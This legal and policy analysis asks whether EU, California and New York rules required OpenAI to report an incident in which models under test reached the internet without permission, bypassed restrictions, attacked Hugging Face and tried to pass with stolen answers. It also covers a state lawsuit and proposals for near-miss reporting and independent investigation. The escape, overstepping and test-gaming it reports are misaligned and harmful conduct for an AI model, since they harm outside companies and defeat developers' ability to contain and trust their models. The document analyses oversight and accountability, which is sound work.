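Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what it knows about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The duty applies only if the Act covers the model and the harm is serious enough, and a similar incident might not meet both conditions.

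It is easier to argue that the rules cover GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, points out that the model has been released and is available in Europe, and that its provider must secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI could reply that it never sold the version it was testing. That reply is weak if the tested and released versions differ only in their safeguards, because a provider could then escape its duties by switching the safeguards off.

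The harm is harder to classify. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody died, and Hugging Face is hard to classify as critical infrastructure. The attack might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data protection law if the private data concerned identifiable people. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the attack better because it has a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's definition. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July, so its deadline under the Code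 would have been 25 July.

Small changes to the facts would weaken the case for a duty to report. If OpenAI had run the test in June, before it launched GPT-5.6, or had tested only the research model, the test would not have involved a released product. If the models had reached the internet but attacked no one, no part of the definition would have applied, even though containment would have failed in the same way.

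In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank CEP in August, Küsters concludes that even the actual attack probably fell outside the reporting rules. He reads Article 2(8) as exempting the test and Article 55(1)(c) as applying only to models on the market. His reading is persuasive for the research model, but he describes the model involved only as unreleased and does not discuss GPT-5.6 Sol. Bastians and Herbosch's reading therefore seems more convincing for this attack, though Küsters's would be more convincing for one that involved only unreleased models. No court has ruled on either reading.

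Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a provider that is unsure can report anyway. OpenAI reported this attack but not the RubyGems incident, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

### When the AI Office found out

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, 高 reports. But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, a day after discovering it. If the official is right, the AI Office heard at most about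 a day before the public did.

OpenAI therefore acted promptly once it knew, but it took a long time to find out. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed models reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant it was, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. A deadline that runs from the day a company becomes aware of an incident does not limit how long the company takes to discover it.

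### What California's SB 53 required

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents applies only to frontier models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has argued that the Hugging Face attack fell outside that duty because of the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If so, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, whatever the models did.

If the models did cross the threshold, the attack would still have to fit one of four categories. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reviewed these categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

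| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | No; the damage was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Disputed |

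The last category has several conditions. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but Arnold and Llerena note that they may just have used every available means, without trying to hide anything. Later details do not settle whether the models tried to conceal their actions. Küsters writes that concealment was not the main problem, because some of the models' written reasoning appeared to recognise that the actions were illegitimate.

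The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether models would attack an outside company. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is materially greater catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries. OpenAI has since called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which makes it easier to argue that this condition is met.

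Besides quarterly summaries to the state, SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to address catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including models that evade oversight. But the law sets no minimum standard for assessing those risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty to report depends on an assessment, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or not at all. The fuller safety report is due only when a developer makes a new frontier model available to others, so the research model never needed one.

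New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. According to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said on X that the version the legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and deceiving the public. The case is *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the 31-page complaint alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards or monitoring and made misleading statements. Bonta called the Hugging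 Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

Neither claim requires OpenAI to have released the models, which is the claims' main advantage over the AI Act. In California a public nuisance is, roughly, something that endangers health or interferes with the enjoyment of life or property for a considerable number of people. An attack on one company may not be enough, but the other alleged incidents could help the state argue that OpenAI's way of testing models is a continuing danger to many people.

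Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. Three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021, partly because it did not think nuisance law should regulate the sale of lawful products. That objection applies less well here because nobody bought the research model, and harm that escapes from a company's premises is closer to a traditional nuisance, such as fumes from a factory.

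The deception claim will depend on what OpenAI told the public about its safety practices and whether it was true. A company that had promised less would be harder to accuse of deception, as is also the case under the Federal Trade Commission's powers.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its business practices, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such an order could apply directly to internal testing, but it would bind only OpenAI. A judge with no technical staff would also have to decide what counts as adequate containment.

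OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point that the problem is common, as The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But this is a limited defence, because a whole industry can be careless. An American court used that reasoning in a 1932 negligence case, *The T.J. Hooper*, when it held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios even though few of their competitors had them. If every lab has the problem, that is a stronger reason to adopt a rule that binds all of them than to leave OpenAI alone.

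The case is at its earliest stage. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was probably not due before mid-December.

### Duties that start before release

Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to cover models that developers use only internally. Developers are often the first to use their most capable models, and they may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitored agents working on its internal coding platform, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that was not monitored by default. A legal duty to contain and monitor any model during tests of dangerous capabilities would address that gap.

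Such a duty would slow research. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and it later delayed some of its most advanced training runs. OpenAI judged the slowdown worthwhile after the attack, but a competitor that has had no such attack may not, which is a reason to put the duty in law.

A badly designed duty could also make testing less informative by discouraging developers from testing models with reduced safeguards, which they need to do to find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The law should instead require stronger containment during these tests. It would also have to exclude the many small experimental models that could not attack anything, though developers cannot always tell which models those are before testing them.

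### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, was a near miss. A duty to report it might have made someone senior at OpenAI ask what it meant, but only if the team that noticed it had passed it on.

A rule requiring developers to report near misses could produce more reports than a regulator can read. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents, the AI Office's safety unit of about 40 people would receive 800 reports, or 20 per person. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so a rule that covered every attempt to cheat would be useless. A better trigger for reporting would be a model gaining access to a system its developer had barred it from. A developer can check whether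 that happened without having to decide, as it must under SB 53, whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

Companies might also look less carefully for problems if every discovery meant trouble with a regulator. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting them combine and anonymise their reports, and asking for only a brief notice while they are still dealing with an incident. The public would then learn less about individual companies. American aviation has used a similar approach since 1976. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. There is no settled model for AI incident reporting, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)* found that proposals had different and even conflicting aims.

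### Investigators with a right of access

Soon after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack in July, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour in the attack and published their own report on 26 August, but they could do so only because OpenAI gave them access.

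Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. In 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight over California, killing the co-pilot. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated, although the spacecraft had never carried a paying passenger, and found that its builder had not protected it against a single human error. AI has no equivalent body, and the AI Office may not have the power to demand access to a model that its provider never releases.

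Guaranteed access would be more burdensome than either of the other proposals. METR and Redwood published about four weeks after their work was announced. At that rate, one team would need more than six years to investigate 80 incidents, so it could investigate only the most serious ones. The investigators would also need access to models that are dangerous if stolen, and thieves could target the investigators as well as the developer.

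People seeking compensation are also at a disadvantage, because American law keeps the Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages. It does so partly so that companies and witnesses will speak freely. The same protection for AI would probably give investigators franker answers, but if Hugging Face ever sued OpenAI for its losses, it could not use the investigators' report.
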